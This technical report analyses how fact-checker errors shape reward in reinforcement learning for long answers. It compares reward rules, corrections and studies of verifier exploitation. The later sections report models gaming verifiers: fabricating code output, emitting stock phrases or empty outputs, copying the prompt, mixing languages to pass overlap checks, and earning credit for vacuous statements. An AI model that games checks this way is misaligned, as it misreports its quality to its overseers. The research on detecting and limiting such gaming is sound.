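The results were less favourable when GPT-4o-mini rated the answers, as its scores hardly changed whether λ was 0, 0.6 or 2. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the published models. That is plausible, but it could also be that changing λ mainly affected the scores given by reward and cost models trained on similar data.

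Chittepu and colleagues prove that the estimate of λ approaches the correct value as the numbers of prompts and samples grow. The bound in their proof is of little practical use when β is small, because it contains a factor that grows exponentially in 1/β. With h up to 1, error counts up to 5, λ searched up to 0.2 and β at 0.1, this factor exceeds 10^17. The calibration prompts also have to resemble those users send. In case the two differ, Chittepu and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation on random resamples of the calibration prompts and using one of the higher values of λ.

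## Random verifier errors under each rule

The examples have assumed so far that the verifier makes no mistakes. Suppose now that it raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of true claims and misses 30 per cent of false ones. Each mistake is random: it doesn't depend on the other claims or on how the model words the answer. A flag is a claim that the verifier marks as wrong, rightly or not. The average number of flags is

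0.05 × true claims + 0.70 × false claims.

Answer A, with 20 true claims, therefore averages one flag. B averages 2.5 flags, 1.1 from its 22 true claims and 1.4 from its two false ones. The short answer C averages 0.3, and the refusal D never gets any.

### The running example with false alarms and missed errors

The table gives each answer's average reward.

| Answer | Average flags | No flags (%) | Hard gate | Halved per flag | Cap, 1 − 0.2k | Weighted sum, w = 0.10 |
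|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 36 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| B | 2.5 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.3 | 74 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| D (refusal) | 0 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Under the hard gate, A passes only if the verifier accepts all 20 claims, and the probability of that is 0.95^20, or 36 per cent. The short answer C now ranks first, although neither A nor C contains an error.

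Under the halving rule, a true claim leaves the reward unchanged in 95 per cent of cases and halves it in the rest, so it multiplies the reward by 0.975 on average. A false claim multiplies it by 0.65 on average. The average reward is therefore 0.80 × 0.975^20 = 0.48 for A and 0.95 × 0.975^22 × 0.65² = 0.23 for B.

Verifier errors lower the reward less under the cap. A keeps its full 0.80 with no flags or one flag, which happens 74 per cent of the time. It gets 0.60 with two flags (19 per cent), 0.40 with three (6 per cent) and 0.20 with four (1 per cent). Its average is 0.73.

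The weighted sum subtracts 0.10 from A and 0.25 from B, which leaves them tied. Each true claim now lowers the score by 0.005 on average and each false one by 0.07, so replacing a true claim with a false one lowers it by 0.065 instead of 0.10. B has two more false claims than A, which lowers its score by 2 × 0.065 = 0.13 relative to A's, and four more claims overall, which lowers it by another 0.02. The total of 0.15 equals B's advantage in helpfulness.

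The reward depends only on flags, so false alarms affect A and C as real errors did in the earlier examples. C overtakes A when the false-alarm rate reaches about 4 per cent under the hard gate, 8 per cent under halving, 14 per cent under the cap and 25 per cent under the weighted sum. Unlike real errors, though, random false alarms don't become rarer when a model gets its facts right. The model can reduce them only by making fewer claims.

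The KL-regularized optimum depends on average rewards, so longer training does not remove these shifts. With β at 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, A's share under the hard gate falls from 97 to 36 per cent, while C's rises from 3 to 56 per cent. A's share falls from 97 to 67 per cent under halving and stays at about 86 per cent under the cap. Under the weighted sum, A's share falls from 61 to 48 per cent and B's rises by the same amount.

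Most of the harm comes from false alarms under strict rules and from missed errors under lenient ones. If the verifier only misses errors, at the same 30 per cent rate, the hard gate still ranks A far above B, at 0.80 to 0.09, but the weighted sum puts B first, at 0.81 to A's 0.80. If the verifier only raises false alarms, the weighted sum ranks A above B again, but the hard gate still ranks C above A.

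### Priority orderings and error limits

A priority ordering by number of flags puts the refusal above A whenever A has at least one flag, which is 64 per cent of the time. C beats A in 54 per cent of comparisons. Under the evenly spaced rank rewards described earlier, C averages 0.73, the refusal 0.63, A 0.52 and B 0.12. With a perfect verifier, A earned 1 and the refusal 0.33, but training would now reinforce the refusal more than A, the accurate long answer. Ranking worsens the effect of verifier errors because a single false alarm can move A from first place to third, however small the difference between one flag and none.

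Constrained training has a different problem, because its limit applies to flags, not errors. Suppose the limit is 0.5 flags per answer and there is no KL penalty. A averages one flag, so the model can't always give it. The best policy gives C about 71 per cent of the time and A otherwise, which averages 0.71 × 0.3 + 0.29 × 1 = 0.5 flags. Average helpfulness is 0.55, compared with 0.8375 under a perfect verifier. This policy makes no factual errors, although the developer meant to allow one for every two answers.

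The multiplier λ rises from 0.075 to 0.5, because moving from C to A adds 0.35 of helpfulness and 0.7 flags. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, λ rises from 0.128 to about 0.58, and the share of refusals rises from less than 0.1 per cent to about 10 per cent. A developer who saw the high multiplier might conclude that the model was making many errors, even though the verifier was producing most of the flags.

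A limit on the share of wrong claims has the same bias, in a form that is easier to correct:

measured rate = false-alarm rate + (1 − false-alarm rate − missed-error rate) × true rate.

In the example, the measured rate is 0.05 + 0.65 × the true rate. A model that answers questions can therefore meet a 5 per cent limit only if it makes no errors. To allow a true error rate of 5 per cent, the developer has to set the limit at 8.25 per cent. If the limit is below 5 per cent, no answer with claims meets it on average, however accurate the answer is. The multiplier then keeps rising until the model refuses often enough to meet the limit, provided that the developer assigns refusals an error rate of zero.

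### J and the speed of learning

The factor of 0.65 in that formula has a name in research on verifiable rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse it as Youden's index, J:

J = 1 − false-alarm rate − missed-error rate.

J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts true and false answers equally often. A negative J means the verifier accepts false answers more often than true ones.

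Their analysis covers tasks where each answer is right or wrong and earns 1 or 0. A right answer's average measured reward exceeds a wrong answer's by J. GRPO divides that gap by the group's standard deviation, σ. If p is the model's probability of giving a wrong answer, then in the simplest case p falls at a speed proportional to

(J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)².

Only J can make this expression negative, so the model improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. Without a KL penalty, random errors that leave J positive change how fast the model learns, but it eventually reaches the same result as it would with a perfect verifier.

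Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the verdicts of the unit tests. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps, without a KL penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of the validation problems.

| J | False alarms (%) | Missed errors (%) | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 20 | 18.6 |
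| 0.3 | 70 | 0 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70 | 14.6 |
| 0.0 | 50 | 50 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 50 | 60 | 0.2 |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy settings would have caught up with the perfect one.

At a J of 0.3, missed errors did more harm than false alarms. Rad and colleagues link this to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict the opposite, that learning is faster without false alarms. The division by σ explains the result better. Early on, when only about 13 per cent of answers are right, a 70 per cent false-alarm rate leaves 4 per cent of answers rewarded, and σ is about 0.19. A 70 per cent missed-error rate leaves 74 per cent rewarded, and σ is about 0.44. By the formula, learning therefore starts more than twice as fast with the false alarms. A developer who leaves out the division has no reason to expect the same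 ordering.

With a KL penalty, random errors also change the optimum. They multiply the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers by J, so the optimum is the same as with a perfect verifier and a KL strength of β / J. At a β of 0.1 and a J of 0.65, the probability of a right answer relative to a wrong one rises by a factor of about 665 at the optimum, instead of 22,000. The developer can undo this by multiplying β by J, but a smaller β makes collapse into a few safe outputs more likely.

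*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, similarly concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, but that they also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a KL penalty is used. The loss varies widely. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40 per cent of maths questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 per cent on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 per cent flipped, even though J was still 0.4. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model and setting.

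### From claims to whole answers

These results are too optimistic for long answers, partly because J scales only the factuality part of a long answer's reward. In maths, the verdict is usually the whole reward, so J scales everything the model learns from. In the weighted sum, a J of 0.65 leaves helpfulness unchanged but reduces the difference in penalty between a true claim and a false one from 0.10 to 0.065. Random errors therefore shift the balance towards helpfulness, and longer training doesn't correct this.

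The other difference is that a maths verifier typically checks one final answer, however long the solution is, while a gate on a long answer combines many verdicts, and a false alarm on any of them fails the whole answer. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such a gate. Its factuality reward is 1 only if a language model finds support in the reference material for every claim in the answer, and 0 otherwise. The full reward also subtracts penalties for bad formatting and information density.

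Take a gate with the example's error rates, and compare an answer of n true claims with one that has n − 1 true claims and a single false one. The difference between their pass rates is J for the whole answer:

J for the answer = 0.65 × 0.95^(n − 1).

| Claims | False alarm on an error-free answer (%) | J for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 26 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 64 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 95 | 0.03 |

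J stays positive at every length, so among answers of the same length, accurate ones still pass the gate more often. But the model can also choose the length. Rad and colleagues assume that a verifier's error rates depend only on whether the answer is right. Here they also depend on length, since an error-free answer fails 64 per cent of the time if it has 20 claims and 26 per cent if it has six. Even when the verifier's mistakes on individual claims are random, the chance that it wrongly fails an answer rises predictably with the number of claims, and the model can lower that chance by saying less.

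In practice, false alarms also tend to cluster, for example on subjects with few web pages. At the same average rate, clustered false alarms let more long answers pass, as clustered real errors do. Xin, whose work the survey covers, found that a maths checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 across eight answers to the same question, although shared difficulty may explain part of this.

The effect of a shared false alarm depends on the rule. If every answer in a group gives the same true founding date and the verifier rejects it each time, each answer loses 0.10 under the weighted sum and the advantages don't change. Under the hard gate, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from the group. But if one answer leaves the date out and passes the gate, training reinforces the omission. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found something similar with code. When they flipped the rewards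 of up to 15 per cent of whole groups, the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of the clean run, but flipping the rewards of 10 per cent of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

### How often fact-checkers are wrong

A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is probably too low. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, people confirmed 97 per cent of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65 per cent of its "unsupported" ones. The error rates also depend on how many claims VeriScore accepts. On prompts other than biographies, it accepted about 62 per cent of the untrained model's claims. Out of 100 claims, it would then accept 60 true ones and 2 false ones, and reject 13 true ones and 25 false ones. It would therefore reject 13 of the 73 true claims, a false-alarm rate of 18 per cent, and accept 2 of the 27 false ones, a missed-error rate of about 7 per cent. On biographies,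 where it accepted about 35 per cent of claims, the same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of 40 per cent and a missed-error rate of 2 per cent. These estimates are rough because the overall audit results may not hold for each set of prompts.

At a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, with 30 per cent of errors still missed, the long accurate answer A averages 0.01 under the hard gate, well below the refusal's 0.10, and slightly less than 0.10 under halving. Under the cap it scores 0.26, against 0.44 for C. Only the weighted sum still ranks A first, at 0.40 against 0.37 for B and 0.33 for C. At a false-alarm rate of 40 per cent, the weighted sum ranks C first.

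Verifiers missed far more errors in other tests. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often each of several fact-checkers accepted claims labelled unsupported in two collections of long answers. EAVer is their own verifier, which groups related claims and searches only when it is unsure. VeriFastScore is a faster relative of VeriScore, and one of the collections is named after it.

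| Fact-checker | Missed errors, VeriFastScore data (%) | Missed errors, FaStFact-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without search | 89 | 90 |
| SAFE | 64 | 66 |
| FActScore | 57 | 47 |
| VeriScore | 55 | 50 |
| EAVer, based on Qwen3-8B | 42 | 36 |
| VeriFastScore | 38 | 36 |

VeriScore misses about half of the errors in this benchmark, whereas the audit implies that it misses very few. The two evaluations use different claims, evidence and standards for "unsupported", so a developer can't assume that an error rate from one evaluation holds in another. The benchmark also scores only extracted claims that closely match a labelled one, so it leaves out false claims that the fact-checker never extracts. Those would be further missed errors in training.

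Part of the difficulty is that people also disagree. In *NewsBench* (2026), which tests AI judges on news reporting, agreement among experts on whether claims were true was only 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. One disputed claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. The AI judge agreed moderately well with the experts' final labels, scoring 0.69 averaged over true and false claims. About 85 per cent of the claims it flagged as false were either false or open to reasonable dispute. For disputable claims, the false-alarm rate depends partly on the standard the developer chooses.

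A lenient standard can nearly remove false alarms. In a control test in *JuryProbe* (2026), a panel of model judges with reference texts accepted all 300 correct claims and 42 of 300 corrupted ones. The references didn't mention the false material the test had added, so a consistency check accepted some of it. With no false alarms and 14 per cent of errors missed, the hard gate would give A its full 0.80, C 0.45 and B only 0.02. Binary RAR's similarly lenient verifier probably helps explain why its hard gate worked on long answers.

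### Soft and hard use of a weak verifier

A verifier that is often wrong can still be useful if the reward doesn't depend on its verdict alone. The clearest experiment is in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on maths questions without known answers. The usual method samples many solutions and treats the most common final answer as correct, which fails when the model often makes the same mistake. The paper adds a small language model as a verifier. It turns each solution into a Python program, runs it and compares the result with the solution's final answer. Solutions that pass get more weight in the vote than those that fail, which count as one vote each. With a weight of 1, the verifier has no effect, and with an infinite weight, every solution that fails is discarded.

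Only 25 to 39 per cent of the solutions the verifiers accepted were correct, depending on the model they checked, but soft weights beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. On the 2024 AIME competition, a weight of 5 raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 15.8 to 20.8 per cent. A weight of 2 came within 0.4 points of that result, a weight of 10 did about as well, and only hard filtering made results worse.

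A verifier with a precision of 25 per cent can still help. Suppose that 8 of 64 solutions give the right answer, 10 give the same wrong answer and the other 46 are scattered across other wrong answers. The verifier accepts 16 solutions: 4 with the right answer, 1 with the popular wrong answer and 11 of the scattered ones. If each accepted solution counts as 5 votes and each rejected one as 1, the right answer gets 4 × 5 + 4 = 24 votes and the popular wrong one gets 5 + 9 = 14. The right answer wins because the verifier accepts a larger share of right solutions than of wrong ones, and its mistakes are spread out.

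Hard filtering fails when the verifier rejects every correct solution. If it rejects 30 solutions that agree on the right answer and accepts two that share a wrong one, the wrong answer wins by two votes to none. If each accepted solution counts as five votes and each rejected one as one, the right answer wins by 30 votes to 10. Liao and colleagues also report that with a very weak verifier of half a billion parameters, the weighted vote became less stable than an ordinary majority vote.

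Among the rules for long answers, the hard gate and strict priority resemble filtering, because one false alarm can override everything else known about the answer. The weighted sum, the cap and mild graded gates resemble soft votes. The comparison is only partial, because the maths experiment had no separate helpfulness score and gave the model no reason to write less. Its weights affected which answer counted as correct, and each solution then earned 1 or 0.

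In Binary RAR, by contrast, an all-or-nothing verdict worked better than a graded one. But the model had learned to exploit the graded score, so the verifier's mistakes weren't random. Together, the two results suggest using a soft reward when mistakes are random and false alarms are common. They don't establish that a soft reward is safer when the model can influence the verdict.

### Allowing for expected false alarms

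The simplest fix is for the gate to allow about as many flags as an error-free answer would get. If it allows one flag, A passes 74 per cent of the time and averages 0.59. C averages 0.44 and B 0.19, so the answers are again ranked in the intended order.

For 20-claim answers, this more lenient gate separates those with one false claim from error-free ones about as well as the strict gate does. It passes 49 per cent of the former and 74 per cent of the latter, a gap of 25 points. The strict gate passes 11 and 36 per cent, which is also a gap of 25 points. For 60-claim answers, the gap is only 3 points under the strict gate but 15 under a gate that allows three flags.

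As with caps, the allowance should depend on a length fixed in advance for each prompt, so that padding a response can't raise the number of errors allowed. Halving and caps can also start at the second flag. In a priority ordering, A would tie with the refusal whenever A had at most one flag, and A would then rank first because it is more helpful.

An error limit needs the same adjustment. The earlier policy, which gives B a quarter of the time and A otherwise, averages 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2.5 = 1.375 flags, so a limit of 1.375 flags allows it again. But the right limit depends on answer length, which the model may change during training. Under a fixed limit on flags, the model can write less to trigger fewer false alarms, then make more real errors without exceeding the limit.

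### Checking flagged claims again

A developer can also send only the flagged claims to a second verifier and keep a flag only if that verifier also rejects the claim. For A, that means about one extra check per answer instead of 20. If the second verifier has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent, the false-alarm rate drops from 5 to 0.25 per cent. The missed-error rate rises from 30 to 51 per cent, because a false claim now gets through if either verifier accepts it.

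The second check is a good trade under the hard gate, where A averages 0.76, C 0.44 and B 0.23. It does harm under the weighted sum with w at 0.10, where B averages 0.85 and A 0.80, because B's two false claims now bring only about one flag. The developer would have to raise w. J falls from 0.65 to 0.49, so the verifier becomes less informative about each claim, even though the second check removes nearly all of the bias against long answers.

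It is hard to find verifiers whose errors are independent. If half of the false alarms arise because no web page covers the claim, a second verifier with the same search results will repeat them. The false-alarm rate then falls only to about 2.5 per cent, and A averages 0.48 under the hard gate. Kohli, in a study covered by the survey, found that nine leading models used as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. A second verifier that uses different documents should therefore help more than another model that reads the same ones.

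Rechecking rejected answers has had mixed results in maths. According to Gupta and Joshi, Xu and colleagues gained 2.6 to 2.8 points by having a small model, TinyV, recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, and this added only 6 per cent to the time per training step. Cai and colleagues also used TinyV this way, but it improved on the rule-based reward for only one of four trained models. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average over six benchmarks fell from 31.6 to 30.1 per cent. TinyV probably accepted some wrong answers along with the right ones it recovered.

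### Correcting the reward for known error rates

Cai and colleagues got better results by using the second check to estimate the false-alarm rate and then correcting the training update. Their starting point is that, for a reward of 0 or 1,

average measured reward = missed-error rate + J × true reward.

The backward correction solves this for the true reward by subtracting the missed-error rate from the measured reward and dividing the result by J. In GRPO, applying the correction before the usual normalization has no effect, because subtracting the group mean removes the constant and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor of J. Cai and colleagues therefore pass the corrected values directly to the update. Dividing by a small J also magnifies random variation.

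Their forward correction avoids the division and needs only the false-alarm rate, f. An accepted answer gets a weight of f and a rejected one a weight of f − 1. If f is 20 per cent, these weights are +0.2 and −0.8. A right answer passes 80 per cent of the time, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If the verifier misses 10 per cent of errors, a wrong answer's average weight is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely and right answers correspondingly more likely.

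To estimate f, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of rejected answers to TinyV. Suppose the checker accepts 600 answers and rejects 400, and TinyV accepts 10 of 40 sampled rejections. That suggests about 100 of the 400 rejected answers were right, so the checker wrongly rejected 100 of 700 right answers, or about 14 per cent. The estimate assumes that TinyV's verdicts are right and that the first checker accepts no wrong answers. With this estimate, the forward correction beat the rule-based reward on all four models, by 1.4 to 2.4 points on average. When they deliberately supplied wrong error rates, the forward correction's results barely changed, while the backward correction did worse if the rates were too high.

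For long answers, the natural place for a correction is the number of errors. Solving the formula for average flags gives

estimated errors = (flags − 0.05 × claims) / 0.65.

A's average is (1 − 1) / 0.65 = 0, and B's is (2.5 − 1.2) / 0.65 = 2. Normalization does not cancel this correction, because answers in a group differ in length and so have different amounts subtracted. In a weighted sum with w at 0.10, the average rewards return to 0.80 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.45 for C, as with a perfect verifier. A limit of 0.5 on the average of this estimate again works as intended for answers of any length. However, the correction makes single rewards noisier, raising the standard deviation of A's reward from about 0.10 to 0.15.

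This works for the sum and the error limit because both depend on the average number of flags. A gate doesn't, so a gate that uses the estimate is still biased. A gate with the right average exists, but it multiplies the reward by about 1.08 for each accepted claim and by −0.46 for each flagged one. A would earn 3.52 with no flags, −1.51 with one and 0.65 with two. These rewards average 0.80, but developers would not want to train on them. Tolerances and second checks suit gates better.

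These corrections all depend on error rates that are about the same for every claim. If the rate is 15 per cent on an obscure subject, A gets three flags on average and the formula counts about three errors that don't exist. Using separate rates for different subjects would reduce this bias. Zhu and Kang, also covered by the survey, found that even with the true error rates, the forward correction failed when the reference labels were wrong in the same way as the model's own answers.

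The verifier's error rates can also change as the model improves. Zhou and colleagues found that a verifier without reference answers rejected a smaller share of wrong answers as the model writing them got stronger, falling from 68 to 17 per cent. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the trained model's own answers, at the start and end of training. For long answers, this means having people label some accepted claims as well as flagged ones, since rechecking only the flagged claims can't show how many errors the verifier misses.

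## Verifier errors the model can learn to exploit

The corrections for random errors assume that the verifier is equally likely to misjudge a claim however the model words it. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts any false claim that an answer credits to unnamed experts. If 5 per cent of the model's answers use this wording at the start, the verifier misses only about 5 per cent of false claims. But a flawed answer earns more reward if it uses this wording, so training makes the wording more common. If every answer ends up using it, the verifier misses every false claim.

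An exploitable error is a mistake tied to a feature of the answer that the model can learn to produce. Gupta and Joshi add that the model has to produce the feature often enough for training to reinforce it. Random errors give the model nothing to exploit, because no wording makes them more likely. J predicts the direction of learning under random errors, but it is a poor guide for exploitable errors because its value changes as the model learns.

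### Planted errors in an arithmetic verifier

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* is the main controlled study, by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026). They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task in which a program can check every answer exactly. They planted one kind of mistake in the verifier and tracked both the reward it gave and the true share of correct answers. Training lasted 500 steps, with four answers to each question.

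| Planted mistake | Qwen3-1.7B, correct (%) | OLMo3-7B, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random missed errors, 50% | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random false alarms, 50% | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| False alarms on a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
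| Accepts any answer with a certain programming word | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random verifier errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers because of their format had the same effect, since the model stopped using that format. Even a verifier that rejected every correct answer in English only caused a longer delay, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

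Training suffered lasting damage when the verifier missed errors in answers that shared a particular feature. For example, a verifier that accepted near misses was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all answers then earned the same reward, so the model had little to learn from and its performance plateaued at a mediocre level.

The two keywords had very different effects because the model did more than insert them. It opened its answer politely when given the polite word and then mostly reasoned correctly, but with the programming word it wrote code and made up the code's output, and its arithmetic became much less accurate.

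### Which features do the most damage

To explain this difference, Egashira and colleagues define a feature's conditional advantage. They score answers with the perfect verifier, compute each answer's group advantage and average it over the answers that contain the feature. A positive value means answers with the feature tend to be better than the rest. The measure uses the true reward, so it doesn't show how much the model gains from fooling the verifier.

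They then trained about 60 more models, each with a different short phrase as the planted feature. The damage depended on the phrase's conditional advantage and on how often the model used it before training. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, even if they were fairly rare, because training on correct answers also made them more frequent. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common but tended to die out if they were rare. For example, two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14, but the first appeared in 12.8 per cent of initial answers and the second in 5.9 per cent. By the end of training, 2 per cent of answers were correct with the first phrase and 89 per cent with the second.

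A verifier with a lower error rate can produce a worse model. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer initially made fewer mistakes than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo. They probably learned from the one-sided error to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

The pattern held in a 32-billion-parameter model and with two other training algorithms. But the experiments used planted errors in arithmetic, and the reward had no helpfulness term. A developer estimating conditional advantage for long answers has to include helpfulness in the true reward, because a behavior such as copying a source is associated with accurate claims but can make an answer useless.

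Systematic errors don't always lead to exploitation. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines a programming test suite, already in use, that accepts some incorrect programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, these false passes raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on unseen problems almost unchanged, and they didn't become more frequent over 800 steps. They occurred on particular tasks with weak tests, and the model learned no general way to trigger them.

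### Collapse under language-model judges

Factuality verifiers are usually language models, which have such weaknesses even when nobody plants them. Gupta and Joshi describe several training runs that collapsed as a result. Zhao and colleagues used a judge that tended to accept answers with a stock opening phrase, and 94 per cent of the trained model's outputs came to consist of such a phrase with no solution. Li, Wu and Liu trained on maths problems with a judge that answered yes or no. Five of their ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs, and this pattern was established within about 170 steps.

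A more accurate judge isn't necessarily harder to exploit. Huang and colleagues found that language-model verifiers were more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit in training. Larger judges also weren't reliably more resistant to the phrases Zhao and colleagues tested.

Verifier accuracy can also change during training, because the model's answers change. Mahmoud and colleagues used a weak judge to score medical answers against a list of criteria. Early in training, 39 per cent of the criteria it newly credited did not deserve credit, and the share later rose to 65 per cent. A strong judge showed no such trend. Zhou and colleagues found a sharper decline, but they were comparing weaker and stronger models outside reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi therefore treat a similar decline during training as a hypothesis for verifiers that have a reference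 answer.

### What each rule pays for an exploit

How much an exploit raises the reward depends on the reward rule. Suppose answer B, which has an h of 0.95 and two false claims, acquires a feature that hides both errors from an otherwise perfect verifier. Its reward rises as follows.

| Rule | B, errors detected | B, errors hidden | Gain | Advantage in a flawed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.73 |
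| Halved per error | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 1.70 |
| Cap, 1 − 0.2k | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 1.15 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Priority ordering, rank rewards | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| Error limit, λ = 0.128 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.67 |

If the verifier misses B's errors, B gains its whole helpfulness reward under the hard gate but recovers only the two penalties of 0.10 under the weighted sum. Under the cap, it gains the difference between h and 0.60. Under the priority ordering, B moves from last place to first, because it now ranks above every answer with a detected error and its high h puts it above the other error-free answers too.

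Once the errors are hidden, every rule ranks B above A. All except the rank rewards give B 0.95 and A 0.80. With β at 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, B then has a probability of 81 per cent at the KL-regularized optimum, the same as without fact-checking.

The rule therefore matters most on hard prompts, where the model can't produce an answer like A. The last column is for a group of four answers with two errors each and h values of 0.95, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50. Only the third answer has the feature, and the column gives its advantage after division by the group's standard deviation. Under the hard gate, the other three get zero reward, so training teaches the model only to use the feature. Under the weighted sum, the answer with an h of 0.95 has an advantage of 1.04, more than twice that of the third answer.

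The gain also shows how much helpfulness the model can give up and still benefit from fooling the verifier. Under the weighted sum, an exploit that lowers B's h by more than 0.20 reduces B's total reward. Under the hard gate, B can become nearly worthless and still earn more than it did when the verifier caught its errors. But if the model can also write A, an exploit that lowers B's h below 0.80 earns less than A under either rule.

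The hard gate's one real advantage is that it doesn't reward partial exploits. If the feature hides only one of B's errors, the reward stays at zero under the hard gate, but rises by 0.10 under the weighted sum, 0.20 under the cap and 0.24 under halving. This protection depends on the verifier checking claims separately, so that a trick has to work on every false claim. It is missing in Binary RAR, where the verifier gives one verdict on the whole answer.

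### How an exploit loosens an error limit

In constrained training, exploiting the verifier on some prompts can also let the model make more errors on the others. Suppose the limit is 0.5 errors per answer, β is 0.1, and the model learns to always give B with its errors hidden on half of the prompts. The verifier then counts no errors on that half, so the average on the other half can rise to 1.0 before the overall average reaches the limit. The multiplier λ falls from 0.128 to 0.073, and the share of B on prompts where the verifier still works rises from 25 to 50 per cent.

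The measured average is still at the limit of 0.5, but the true average is 1.5. A developer who watches only the measured error count and λ would see a model that seems to need less and less pressure to stay accurate. As λ falls, the model gains less from the exploit, which now avoids a penalty of only 2λ. But by then the model has already learned the exploit, and the reward gives it no reason to stop. Separate limits for different subjects would keep an exploit in one subject from loosening the limits on the others.

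### An insurance model that copied its prompt

A case close to factuality comes from Ant Group, which trained a family of models to answer insurance questions. In *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) based part of the reward on the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), which checks whether a source text supports a summary of it. They had to revise this reward three times.

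1. The first version penalized unsupported content, and the model began to copy the prompt word for word.
2. The second added a penalty for sequences of words that overlapped with the prompt. The model then mixed Chinese and English, which got past the overlap check.
3. The third required a consistent language, and the model fell into repetitive sentence structures.
4. The fourth added a penalty for repetition.

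The verifier may have made no mistake in the first round, since a source does support text copied from it. The reward was flawed because it measured only support, as with the filler claims that earned credit for precision. The reward also has to include helpfulness, and the rule for combining the two still matters. If a judge gives copied text a helpfulness score h of 0.10, a weighted sum gives it 0.10, far below the 0.75 that B gets when its errors are detected. A hard gate also gives copied text 0.10 but gives B zero, so on hard prompts training would still favour copying.

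The final 32-billion-parameter model had a hallucination rate of 0.6 per cent, against 2.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B. HHEM supplied both the training signal and this measurement, so the low rate could partly reflect the model learning to satisfy HHEM. The model also went through much other training, and Zhu and colleagues don't give separate results for the four versions. Their better evidence comes from a larger model in the family, which had a factuality rate of 92.5 per cent in a blind comparison on real customer questions, against 89.6 per cent for a general model fine-tuned on the same business data.

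### Credit for empty statements

An exploit can also raise the helpfulness score. Fan and Yoon describe a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after getting a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, without asking where the patient lives, yet the judge marks the criterion as met. Fan and Yoon call this Vacuous Credit, meaning credit for information or an action that the answer leaves out.

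Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on health conversations with two different judges. In both cases the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell. In the deletion test described earlier, the two training judges kept most of their awards even when the required content was removed. They kept more, 93 and 95 per cent, in a control that removed only generic statements, so the required content still had some effect.

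These errors can change which answers training reinforces. Under the hard gate, the short answer C had an advantage of +0.11. If 0.20 of its h was undeserved, its correct reward would be 0.25 and its advantage −0.04.

A fact-checker can't catch empty statements, because they contain nothing false. If vague assurances raised C's h from 0.45 to 0.85, C would overtake A under every rule, including strict priority. Some rules limit this exploit in answers with detected errors. Raising B's h adds nothing to its reward under the hard gate or at the cap, and halving passes on only a quarter of the increase, but the weighted sum credits it in full.

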